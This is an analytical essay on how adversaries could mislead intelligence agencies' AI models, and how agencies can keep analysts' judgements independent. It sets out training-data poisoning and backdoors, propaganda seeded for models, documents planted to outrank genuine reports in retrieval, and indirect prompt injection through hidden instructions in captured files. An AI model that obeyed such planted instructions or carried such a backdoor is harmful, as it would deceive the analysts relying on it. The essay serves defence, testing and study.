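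In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the training data. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, so a larger training set didn't protect the model. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned finished models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

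The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could make Claude believe that an army is harmless. Its largest model is probably far smaller than today's frontier models. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and a related backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Gibberish would also be useless to the general, because the analyst would report a fault.

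A false belief is probably harder to plant in a model than a backdoor. If a backdoor's trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it. But a false claim that an army exercises only in October has to compete with everything accurate that people have written about that army. There is a great deal of such text about a famous army, but there might be only a handful of pages about one garrison in a region with few reporters, and an adversary could easily produce more than that.

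A more useful backdoor for the general would make a model treat certain messages as unimportant. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies computer security alerts, a task fairly close to intelligence triage. The general's officers could easily deliver the trigger by saying it in calls that they expect NSA to intercept. There seems to be no public case of anyone doing this to an intelligence agency.

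The government worried in court that Anthropic might poison its own model, but an outsider could also try to poison it through fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, although researchers have studied this route less. Such an attack could matter for a government version that gets extra training in a border dialect, if only a few people can supply or check the text.

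### The Pravda network

Russia may already be trying to influence models through the web. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a group of sites known as the Pravda network, which has no connection to the newspaper. The network published 3.6 million articles that year, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network's roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than write their own.

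Hardly anyone seems to read these sites. The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, therefore suspects that they are meant for machines, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic. Its researchers describe the aim as potential rather than proven in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. That caution is right, because a propaganda office paid per article would produce much the same sites even if it weren't targeting machines.

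NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in a Harvard journal, found a much lower rate of 5 per cent. Its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers, but only four of those used them to support the falsehood.

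The Harvard researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. They attribute most of the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published very little. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came in answers to the three questions about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked.

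That is a good answer to the claim that Russia has corrupted chatbots in general, but a weaker one to the claim that Russia is trying to. The researchers argue that successful grooming would produce citations on all kinds of questions, but a sensible deceiver would concentrate on subjects that few other sources cover. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of Russian state media in chatbot answers, describes grooming as targeting data voids, so grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. The Harvard study is also small, and the researchers collected all its answers on one day in April 2025.

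An intelligence analyst is much more likely than an ordinary user to ask about a data void. The Harvard researchers reassure the public that false claims surface only when someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. A question about fuel deliveries to one garrison meets the first two conditions. Using a second vendor's model may not help, because several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same questions. About a third of the answers that didn't endorse a claim could still mislead an analyst, because they presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports" and so gave an invented story more credibility than it deserves.

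These audits don't show how much of the propaganda the models learned in training. The chatbots in the Harvard study could search the web, so a Pravda page they cited may have come from a search. On JWICS, the same story would reach the model only through its training or an imported document.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI models still cite Russian propaganda. In July, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* that Gemini and other models had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including for a claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Such examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

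*Friend or Foe?* (2026) is more relevant to classified networks because it tested models that anyone can download and run offline. The four models share a common base, but their developers tuned them for different language communities. The researchers asked about ten disputed wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when they asked in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly. Four models are too few to generalise much from, but tuning a model for a language evidently doesn't guarantee that it will resist propaganda in the region where that language is spoken. An agency would have to test Claude Gov in each language its analysts use.

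### Documents planted for retrieval

Retrieval gives the general a quicker route, because he doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model. He needs to get a document into the material the agency collects. He could publish it on a local news site, leave it on a computer he expects NSA to break into, or have a double agent hand it over. An air gap can't keep these documents out, since agencies bring in foreign material on purpose.

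In the earlier search, the model received the eight highest-scoring passages, including NSA's report on the fuel trucks, which scored 0.62, and NGA's report on the tents, which scored 0.58. If the general gets seven invented accounts of an exercise into the library and each scores 0.60, the report on the tents drops out. The model then receives seven passages that support his story and the report on the fuel trucks, which an exercise would also explain.

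An adversary can't see the agency's files, but may be able to test how well their passages match the questions analysts are likely to ask. AWS also sells Titan, the first embedding model it offered on its classified clouds, to ordinary customers. An adversary could use Titan to see how a passage scores for a given question, but not which of the agency's documents it would have to outscore.

A careless reader could also mistake the seven accounts for seven independent sources. The Pravda network republishes the same material across many sites. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it. Human analysts also mistake repetition for confirmation, as they did with Curveball. But a person who reads the same odd phrase in seven articles may become suspicious, while a model asked only for a summary may write that "multiple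 reports" describe an exercise.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An adversary can also hide instructions to the model in a document, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The model receives this text in the same context as the agency's instructions and has no completely reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from evidence it should analyze. If a captured logistics file includes a sentence telling AI systems to describe all fuel movements as routine, the model may obey it.

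Hidden text has already been used to try to manipulate AI models in a much less serious setting. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with concealed instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. The writers expected some human reviewers to pass the papers to a chatbot without reading them closely. An analyst who has one morning to get through 500 reports might also give them to a model without reading them closely.

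Developers train their models to ignore such instructions. This training often works, but it can fail. The danger grows when a model works as an agent. If one agent reads the file and writes notes for a second, the second may treat the general's instruction as advice from a trusted source. On a classified network, the air gap makes it much harder for a hijacked agent to send secrets out, but the agent could still leave the fuel trucks out of its notes.

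The general takes a considerable risk with this method. A forged report that fails to convince may pass for an honest mistake, but a hidden instruction is clear evidence of deception if anyone finds it. The analyst would also learn from it which conclusion he wanted her to reach.

### Signals that a model ranks low

The general may only need to keep real signals away from analysts. Armies have long used code words, such as "tea" for fuel, without any help from AI. The general can now also test harmless-sounding conversations on a public model to see which it rates as uninteresting. This rehearsal is less reliable than the others because the NSA's first filter is probably a small, specialised model that he can't buy. He also has to keep the code simple enough for his own drivers to follow without delivering fuel to the wrong place.

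The adversary can also flood the filter with false alarms, which is cruder but doesn't require him to know how the filter works. In the earlier example, the filter passed about 10,000 items a day, and ten analysts who could read 4,800 of them found about 43 that mattered. If his officers make 10,000 alarming but meaningless calls in a day and the filter passes them all, the analysts will find only about 21. But such a flood would itself be a warning to the analysts.

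An adversary could also exploit the analyst feedback used to retrain the filter. If its army moves fuel and makes urgent calls each October, then returns to base, analysts will correctly mark the calls as useless, and the filter will score similar calls low when the army really attacks. Egypt's exercises along the Suez Canal had a similar effect on Israeli analysts before the 1973 war.

### The November 2026 breach

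Fortitude's planners knew what the Germans believed because they could read German messages. A breach that American officials discovered in 2026 raises the possibility that a foreign government could watch American analysts in a similar way. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Volz, Pager and Barnes, 24 November) reported that an intruder had broken into an open-source analysis system used by the CIA and ODNI. Its sources said the breach exposed some unclassified information but no classified material, and may have exposed other agencies' information too. A source told DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, that the disruption was over.

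Officials haven't disclosed what the intruder saw. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*, neither the New York Times nor the Associated Press established whether anyone had viewed, copied or removed data. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* reports that the intrusion happened several weeks before it became public and may have affected NGA's information.

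Responsibility for the breach is also uncertain, but by early December US officials were "more confident" that hackers with links to China were behind it, according to a New York Times report summarised in IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*. China denies involvement. The hackers most likely used Artex, a freely available AI tool that automates break-ins, though Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's public alert about Artex didn't connect it to these breaches. A China-connected group had used the same tool against more than 200 organisations, so the intruder may have been attacking many targets and not the CIA in particular.

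Any link between the hack of CIA and ODNI systems and deception is inferred. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) notes that search histories, saved queries and notes could reveal what analysts are tracking, but nobody has confirmed that the intruder reached any of these. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said access to searches could give insight into American priorities and blind spots.

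Such records would be useful to the general. If analysts keep searching for the army's "annual exercise", he knows which story they already half believe. If they follow four local news sites, he knows where to plant an article. If they watch the roads but never look up the railway, he can send the ammunition by rail. He could then release one false story and see whether the searches change. A chatbot's log would reveal even more than a list of keywords, because people tend to tell a chatbot what they want to know and why. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* mentions that Osiris, the CIA's open-source platform, has a chatbot for analysts, but news reports haven't identified Osiris as the breached system.

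An intruder could learn only so much, because analysts should keep their most sensitive questions off an unclassified system, and a search for a town doesn't reveal what a secret report says about it. An intruder who could also change files might plant documents directly, but there is no public evidence that this happened. Still, open-source systems have to connect to the internet to collect anything, as Bernstein noted. The air gap around JWICS therefore doesn't protect some of the work that later feeds into its reports.

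### Defences

Good records of provenance, meaning where each document came from and who handled it, would weaken several of these attacks. If the software groups the seven accounts of an exercise by origin, the analyst sees one anonymous article and six copies. A model could help with the grouping, because computers are good at finding near-identical text. But a report with a genuine origin can still be false. A digital signature can show that a message came from the general's headquarters, but he may have written it to mislead.

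Developers can apply the same idea to training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. It also filtered Russian-language pages by subject, because Russian law suppresses other views on some topics and so leaves mostly the state's version online. To the developers' knowledge, nobody had done this before for a language model. But a blocklist only covers sites that someone has already identified, and intelligence analysts need a model that can describe what Russian propaganda claims. Labeling training text by origin would serve them better, but an agency that buys a commercial model can't inspect the training data and has to rely on the developer.

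Human source validation is the older defence against a false agent. Officers check the agent's access and motives, and whether his earlier reports proved true. Their findings have to reach the model along with his report. If software splits the file into passages and separates the agent's claim from the warning that nobody has validated him, a search may return the claim without the warning. Attaching the warning to every passage would easily fix this.

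But validation can fail against a well-run double agent. The British let Garbo send the Germans a true warning of the Normandy landings, timed to arrive too late to be useful. This raised his standing, and the Germans later awarded him the Iron Cross. A model that weighs sources by their past accuracy would also have rated him as reliable.

Agencies can also test their own systems with planted material. Testers put invented reports into a copy of the document library, so that nobody using the real one is misled, and count how often they end up in the model's answers as fact. If all 60 plants in a test fail, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that plants of that kind succeed less than about 5 per cent of the time. But an adversary will use the best of the thousands of plants it has tried out beforehand. Testers should therefore also look for the most effective plants, and repeat the test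 whenever a new model or filter arrives.

Such tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and in some of the experiments, phrases that closely resembled the trigger also had little effect. A tester would have to guess almost the exact words. The developer has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because it can search the training data as well as the finished model, and the attacker has to choose his documents before the search begins.

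The strongest defence against staged phone calls is probably to check them against another kind of collection, especially one that is hard to fake. A general can script a hundred calls in an afternoon, but he will find it much harder to fake the return of several thousand soldiers to their barracks while they are still at the border. If the calls suggest that an exercise ends on Friday, a satellite can photograph the barracks on Saturday. An analyst should examine the image before reading the model's summary of the calls, because the summary may influence what she sees.

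Agreement between channels isn't enough, because an adversary may influence all of them. In 1944 the Germans had agents, intercepted radio traffic and some aerial photographs, and all three suggested that the invented army group was real. But the British controlled the agents, the Allies wrote the radio messages, and Allied fighters limited what German aircraft could photograph. The DIA analyst therefore needs to ask which of her channels the general could have manipulated. If he knows when the satellite passes, he can have buses outside the barracks on Saturday, so a picture taken at a time he doesn't expect would be better evidence.

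## Ways to keep analytic judgements independent

A satellite picture that the general can't anticipate is good evidence, but it does little to make agencies' judgements independent if DIA, INR and the CIA all ask the same model to interpret it. Agencies have at least six ways to keep their analysts' judgements independent, and each addresses only some of the influences the analysts share.

| Measure | What it separates | What the analysts still share |
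|---|---|---|
| Analysts record a first judgement before they consult the model | Their own reading from the model's answer | The filter, the search and the reports |
| Rival teams use different models | Weights | The filter, often the templates, and mistakes common to most models |
| Teams use different files or prompts | Search results and instructions | Weights |
| A small team works without models | Weights, prompts and summaries | Machine translations and whatever the filter passed |
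| A model argues the opposing case | The aim of the prompt | Weights, unless the critic is a different model |
| Papers state where a model contributed | Nothing, but readers can see the overlap | Everything they shared before |

### A first judgement before the model's answer

Analysts could record their own estimates before they read a model's draft. The DIA analyst, for example, would read the reports on the massed army and enter "attack, 80 per cent" with two sentences of reasons. Software could withhold the draft until she had done this. It would also save her estimates from before and after she read the draft, so a reviewer could see how much it had changed her judgement. In the earlier example, the gap between INR and DIA narrowed from 60 points to 30 after the analysts used a model. With the first estimates on file, whoever drafts the joint assessment would know about the original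 60-point gap.

There seems to be no published trial of letting intelligence analysts work before the model does. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, give a different reason for letting people go first. They gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its work with that of untrained online workers in an earlier study. The workers found 17 of the relevant facts and reported them all in full. GPT-4 mentioned six when it went straight to hypotheses, none of them in full, and nine when it worked step by step. Li and colleagues suggest that people could gather the facts and the model could combine them. This was one small case, and current models would probably miss fewer facts because GPT-4 is an old model.

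The intelligence community's own rule on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doesn't go as far. It requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" what an AI system recommends, which protects analysts who disagree with a draft but doesn't help those who never formed their own view.

Recording a first judgement might take ten minutes, which matters little for a long paper but a lot in a crisis. Crises are also when people are most likely to accept a machine's answer unchecked, so agencies should be reluctant to exempt them. The measure fails if analysts type "50 per cent" just to unlock the draft, or if they form their first judgement from a machine-written summary. An analyst may also defend her first number simply because it is on record. Keeping these numbers out of performance reviews would make it easier for her to change her mind.

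### Different models for rival teams

Pfaff recommends that agencies combine several AI models with human judgement, so that the tools don't all push analysts towards the same answer. NSPM-11 should make it easier to buy several models, but the gain in independence may be small. Suppose the errors of three teams correlate at 0.8 when they share a model and 0.6 when each has its own. Separate models would then raise the effective number of independent judgements from about 1.15 to 1.36. If each team's troop count is typically off by 10,000, the average of the three would typically be off by about 9,300 with a shared model and 8,600 with separate ones.

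Separate AI models help more with warning. Under the beta-binomial model used earlier, if each of the three teams misses 20 per cent of attacks, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the share of attacks that all three miss from 15.3 to 10.9 per cent. The president would get no warning of those attacks.

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 may be optimistic, since Hossain and colleagues found that changing companies made hardly any difference. If the separate models also make the teams' typical errors more than about 9 per cent larger, the average is no better than it was with the shared model. An agency should therefore choose a second model by testing which mistakes it makes on the agency's own questions, rather than relying on a change of company.

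Using separate models requires testing each one and rebuilding its prompts and workflows, as the Pentagon had to do when it took Claude out of Maven. Analysts can also accidentally undo the separation. If the DIA team's model summarises a paper that INR wrote with another model, both models' mistakes end up in DIA's draft.

### Different files and prompts

Teams can also keep the same model and change its inputs. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation between copies of one small model from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving each copy a different role. For three teams, that would raise the effective number from 1.36 to 1.60, slightly more than the gain from three vendors in the last example. New prompts also cost far less than new vendors. But the copies answered short test questions, and a role such as "sceptic" may matter less when all three copies read the same 500 reports.

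Separate files are riskier. If INR never sees NSA's report about the fuel trucks, its paper will differ from DIA's because INR is missing evidence, and an official may mistake the difference for a second opinion. Directive 505 also discourages separate files by requiring AI systems' access to data to follow the community's "responsibility to provide" principle, which favours sharing information between agencies. The community's chief AI officer must promote systems that work together and try to consolidate AI work with the Defense Department. These aims are sensible, but they will tend to give agencies the same search indexes and tools.

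As a compromise, both teams could search everything they are cleared to read, but with different embedding models and different questions. The agent's remark about Friday might come ninth in DIA's results and third in INR's. The teams could exchange lists of the passages they used before they publish, so that if DIA had overlooked the remark, it would find it on INR's list.

Giving each agency its own prompt can do harm if the agencies write instructions that favour what they already believe. One safer approach is to vary the starting point and leave the conclusion open. DIA's prompt could direct the model to assess first what a foreign army is able to do, while INR's could direct it to start with what that army's government would gain.

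### A team without models

A small team that reads the reports itself shares none of the weights, prompts or summaries that the others use. To estimate its value, let *rᵢⱼ* be the correlation between the errors of teams *i* and *j*. When the correlations differ, the effective number for a simple average becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N^2}{N+2\sum_{i<j}r_{ij}}.$$

If two teams share a model and correlate at 0.8, while a third works without one and correlates at 0.3 with each of them, the three are worth 9/5.8, or about 1.55 independent judgements. Three teams with three different models were worth only 1.36. The first arrangement remains better unless the typical error of the team without a model is more than about 23 per cent larger than that of the others.

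The weak point is the assumed correlation of 0.3, which nobody has measured. At 0.6, the three teams would count as about 1.29 independent judgements, and using separate models would be better. Kohli's evidence that each model has its own blind spots is some reason to expect a lower correlation.

Reading by hand is slow, and if the team can read only 50 reports while the others go through summaries of 500, it may miss the one that matters. An agency should probably reserve the team for a few questions on which a shared mistake would be disastrous, such as warning of war. Junior analysts could also learn to judge evidence by working on the team, and its work would continue if a court ruling or an outage left everyone else without a model. The team could also help with the audits of rejected material.

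Keeping the team separate would take some effort. Its members will still receive machine translations and colleagues' papers that began as a model's draft, and they need to know which papers began that way. Managers could also staff the team with people no other office wanted, or treat its objections as a formality, which is an old complaint about the use of devil's advocates.

### A model that argues the opposing case

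Agencies are more likely to adopt this measure than any other, because asking a model to argue against a draft takes only a minute. A good critic needs to think of explanations that the analyst missed, and models are fairly good at this. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4 covered 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key, six of them in full, while online workers covered four.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with 15 newer models. The researchers took 988 cases from research papers, financial analyses and reports on accidents and computer failures, removed the conclusions, and asked each model what might explain the remaining facts. Another model then compared the answers in pairs. The comparisons also included the hypotheses from the original expert documents, without identifying their source. These ranked fourth, behind the answers from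 Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Human experts judged 1,500 of the pairs, and their judgements produced nearly the same ranking.

The result overstates the models' advantage a little, because GPT-5.4 extracted the experts' hypotheses from documents that people had written after reaching a conclusion, and those may be a poor record of what the experts considered along the way. The experts' hypotheses also came second in accident investigation, probably the field most like intelligence work. More importantly for independence, the test ranks the quality of each model's answer and doesn't measure whether two models produce different explanations. If they all list an attack, an exercise and a bluff, using a second model adds no new explanations.

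Zhong and colleagues also let the models use 12 techniques adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts, including analysis of competing hypotheses. The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, on a scale where about 365 points separated the best model from the worst. Working through the techniques sometimes shortened the list of candidate explanations. Similarly, GPT-4 covered only three hypotheses for the terrorist plot when it worked step by step. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that a model will criticise a draft better if it follows the analysts' own procedures.

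A model assigned to dissent is playing a role, even if it produces excellent alternatives. In Nemeth's experiments, sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking than role-players did. Those experiments predate language models, so a model's objections might work better or worse than a role-player's. But a model produces objections only while someone keeps prompting it, whereas a colleague who believes the army is on exercise will raise the point again at the next meeting.

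The critic also shouldn't be the model that wrote the draft. It would be better for another company's model to list the alternatives, and for an analyst who hasn't seen the draft to review them alongside the reports. If she finds an alternative convincing, the agency has a sincere dissenter. Managers should also count how often the model's objections change a paper. If they almost never do, the exercise mainly lets managers claim that they considered alternatives.

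### Stating where a model contributed

DIA and INR might both conclude that an attack is likely from the same machine-written summary. If both papers identify that summary, a reader can count the two conclusions as a single judgement. Several official rules already require parts of this disclosure.

The Director of National Intelligence signed Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and the new administration's first amendments to it were technical. The directive requires that recipients of intelligence data be told, for instance by a watermark, if AI "produced or substantially influenced" it. This rule has exceptions for security, operations, and the protection of sources and methods. Agencies must enter each of their models in a central registry. They must also keep records that trace an AI system's outputs to its inputs, "to the maximum extent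 practicable", and audit their systems periodically.

These duties could support a good labelling system, but the registry lists models, not the papers that relied on them. Watermarks on DIA's and INR's papers would show that both had used AI, but not that both had used the same answer. The directive also doesn't define "substantially influenced", so an analyst who rewrote every line of a model's draft but kept its conclusion might reasonably leave off the label.

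Free public chatbots are mostly exempt from the directive if an agency uses them unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. Three analysts could therefore take the same background facts from one chatbot, and the directive would not require them to say so. Because agencies depend on each other's AI, the directive requires them to give at least 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. The community's chief AI officer must also set up procedures for sharing information about risks to safety, security and trustworthiness, at least for AI systems that contractors develop, deploy or use. It isn't clear whether a model's repeated errors about one particular army would count as such a risk.

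The other main rule is Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to 2 December 2024. It covers how to cite public information, commercial data and open-source intelligence. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that wasn't public, and a trainer of open-source analysts said it also applies to all-source analysis. Pangea Research, which publishes guides to the community's sourcing rules, says analysts must treat an AI tool as a source and cite it in enough detail for readers to judge its contribution. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, an ODNI adviser says analysts can cite an AI system's judgements or scores and how the system reached them.

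Under the standard, if a data provider isn't the original source, the citation should identify who created the data, where they are hosted and any changes made to them. These details would help a reader see that seven articles about an exercise are copies of one. If a source changes rapidly and helped shape a paper's conclusions, the agency must also keep a record of it for at least a year after publication. A year may be too short, since it can take longer to discover that an assessment was wrong.

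The sample citation in Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a vendor's summary of the standard, names the AI platform and quotes the prompt but omits the model version, so a reader couldn't tell whether two papers written a month apart used the same weights. The standard covers public and commercial material, so a model's summary of NSA intercepts appears to fall under the older Directive 206, which sets the general rules for citing sources.

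Directive 206 dates from 2015 but could cover models with little change. According to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, analysts must cite a source whenever a judgement, an alternative hypothesis or a level of confidence depends on it. The directive itself, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, provides for new standards when "unique or emergent types of sources" don't fit the existing citation format. ODNI could treat a model's answer as such a source, even when all the documents behind it are secret.

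Congress may also change the rules. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (May 2026), includes a section on standards for all-source analysis. Another section calls for clear labels on AI outputs, but only in the process of choosing military targets. The bill would also abolish the position of the intelligence community's Chief Data Officer, who under Directive 505 sets the standards for documenting training data, so ODNI would have to assign that task to someone else.

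The missing record of which model answers each paper used would be fairly easy to create. The software could number every answer and store it with the model version, the prompt and the passages the search returned. Each paper would then list the numbers of the answers it used. If DIA's and INR's papers both list answer 4471, the overlap is obvious. If they list different answers from the same model, a reader could compare the passages returned for each. Some numbers might have to be hidden from readers without the right clearance, but a computer could still check for matches and report only that two papers overlap.

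Such a list would also help after a mistake. ODNI already has standards and procedures for revised or recalled intelligence products. If an agency discovered that a model had been misreading a dialect, it could use the list to find every paper that might need correcting.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that divides an argument into claims, evidence, assumptions and objections, and records where each part came from. An AI model can propose changes, but they don't enter the argument until a person accepts them. Vink and colleagues tried the program with four professionals, none of them an intelligence analyst, and didn't measure whether it made people's conclusions more independent. A record like this would at least let a reviewer see when an analyst had accepted proposals too quickly to have considered them, such as 30 in two minutes.

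Labels take little effort if the software fills them in. Their main weakness is that readers may stop noticing them once nearly every paper has one. A statement such as "these two papers rely on the same summary" would be much more useful than a general notice that AI contributed, because readers would know not to count the papers as two fully independent judgements.

### A test an agency could run

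Most of the figures behind these measures come from exam questions, forecasting sites or invented examples. An agency could replace them with its own by testing analysts on past questions with known answers, such as whether an army crossed a border within 30 days. Directive 505 requires agencies to keep testing their AI for unexpected changes in performance, but they can do that without checking whether two analysts make the same mistakes.

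The test needs four groups, with two analysts from each group answering every question separately. The first group works without a model, and the second uses a shared model. Analysts in the third group record a first judgement before using that same model, and in the fourth the two analysts use different models. Everyone gets the reports that were available at the time, with later conclusions removed. Zhong and colleagues used a second AI agent to look for facts that revealed the answer, and human experts then approved 92 per cent of a sample of cases. The events should be too recent to appear in the models' training data. Analysts may also remember the outcomes, so the questions should come from regions they don't cover, although this makes the test harder for them because they can't use their specialist knowledge.

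With 500 questions, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Both wrong | One wrong | Both right | Both wrong, as a share of questions with any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 66 | 168 | 266 | 28% |
| Same model | 88 | 74 | 338 | 54% |
| Same model after a first judgement | 64 | 122 | 314 | 34% |
| Different models | 69 | 112 | 319 | 38% |

In this example, individual analysts are wrong 30 per cent of the time without a model and 25 per cent of the time in each of the other groups. The three ways of using a model differ in the last column, but an agency that measured only individual accuracy would think them equally good. The group without a model also shows how much analysts' mistakes overlap because of hard questions or common training. If all the questions were equally hard and the analysts' mistakes were unrelated, two analysts in that group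 would both be wrong on only 45 questions.

The number of questions depends on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares in the last column for two groups. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent risk of finding one that isn't there, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

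questions on which at least one analyst is wrong. Telling the shared model from no model takes about 52 such questions. Since only 32 per cent of questions in the shared-model group produce any mistake, the agency has to ask about 160. Telling the shared model from different models takes about 450, so 500 is a reasonable target. It should ask more if many of the questions come from the same few crises, because those aren't really separate tests.

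The four groups would make 4,000 judgements. At half an hour each, that is 2,000 hours, or about one analyst's working year. Forty analysts could do the work in 50 hours each without anyone seeing the same question twice.

The agency could use the same papers to examine whether a model meets Directive 203's standards of objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources. Air Force intelligence staff have asked, through Air University, how anyone could verify this. They note that models can invent sources and give different answers to identical inputs, but they propose no method. Reviewers who didn't know which papers had involved a model could check whether each citation supports its sentence. Testers could also run the same question several times, varying only the political party of the official asking, to see whether the model's conclusion changes. The agency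 would still need the table of shared errors, because two papers can meet all three standards and be wrong for the same reason.

The test can't directly measure the danger that worries agencies most, which is that everyone will miss the same surprise attack. By the same formula, detecting a rise in joint misses from 3 to 9 per cent would take about 240 attacks for each group, and there haven't been that many with usable files. The agency would have to use more common events, such as missile tests, border closures and cabinet dismissals, and assume that analysts who make the same mistakes about those will also make the same mistakes about a war.
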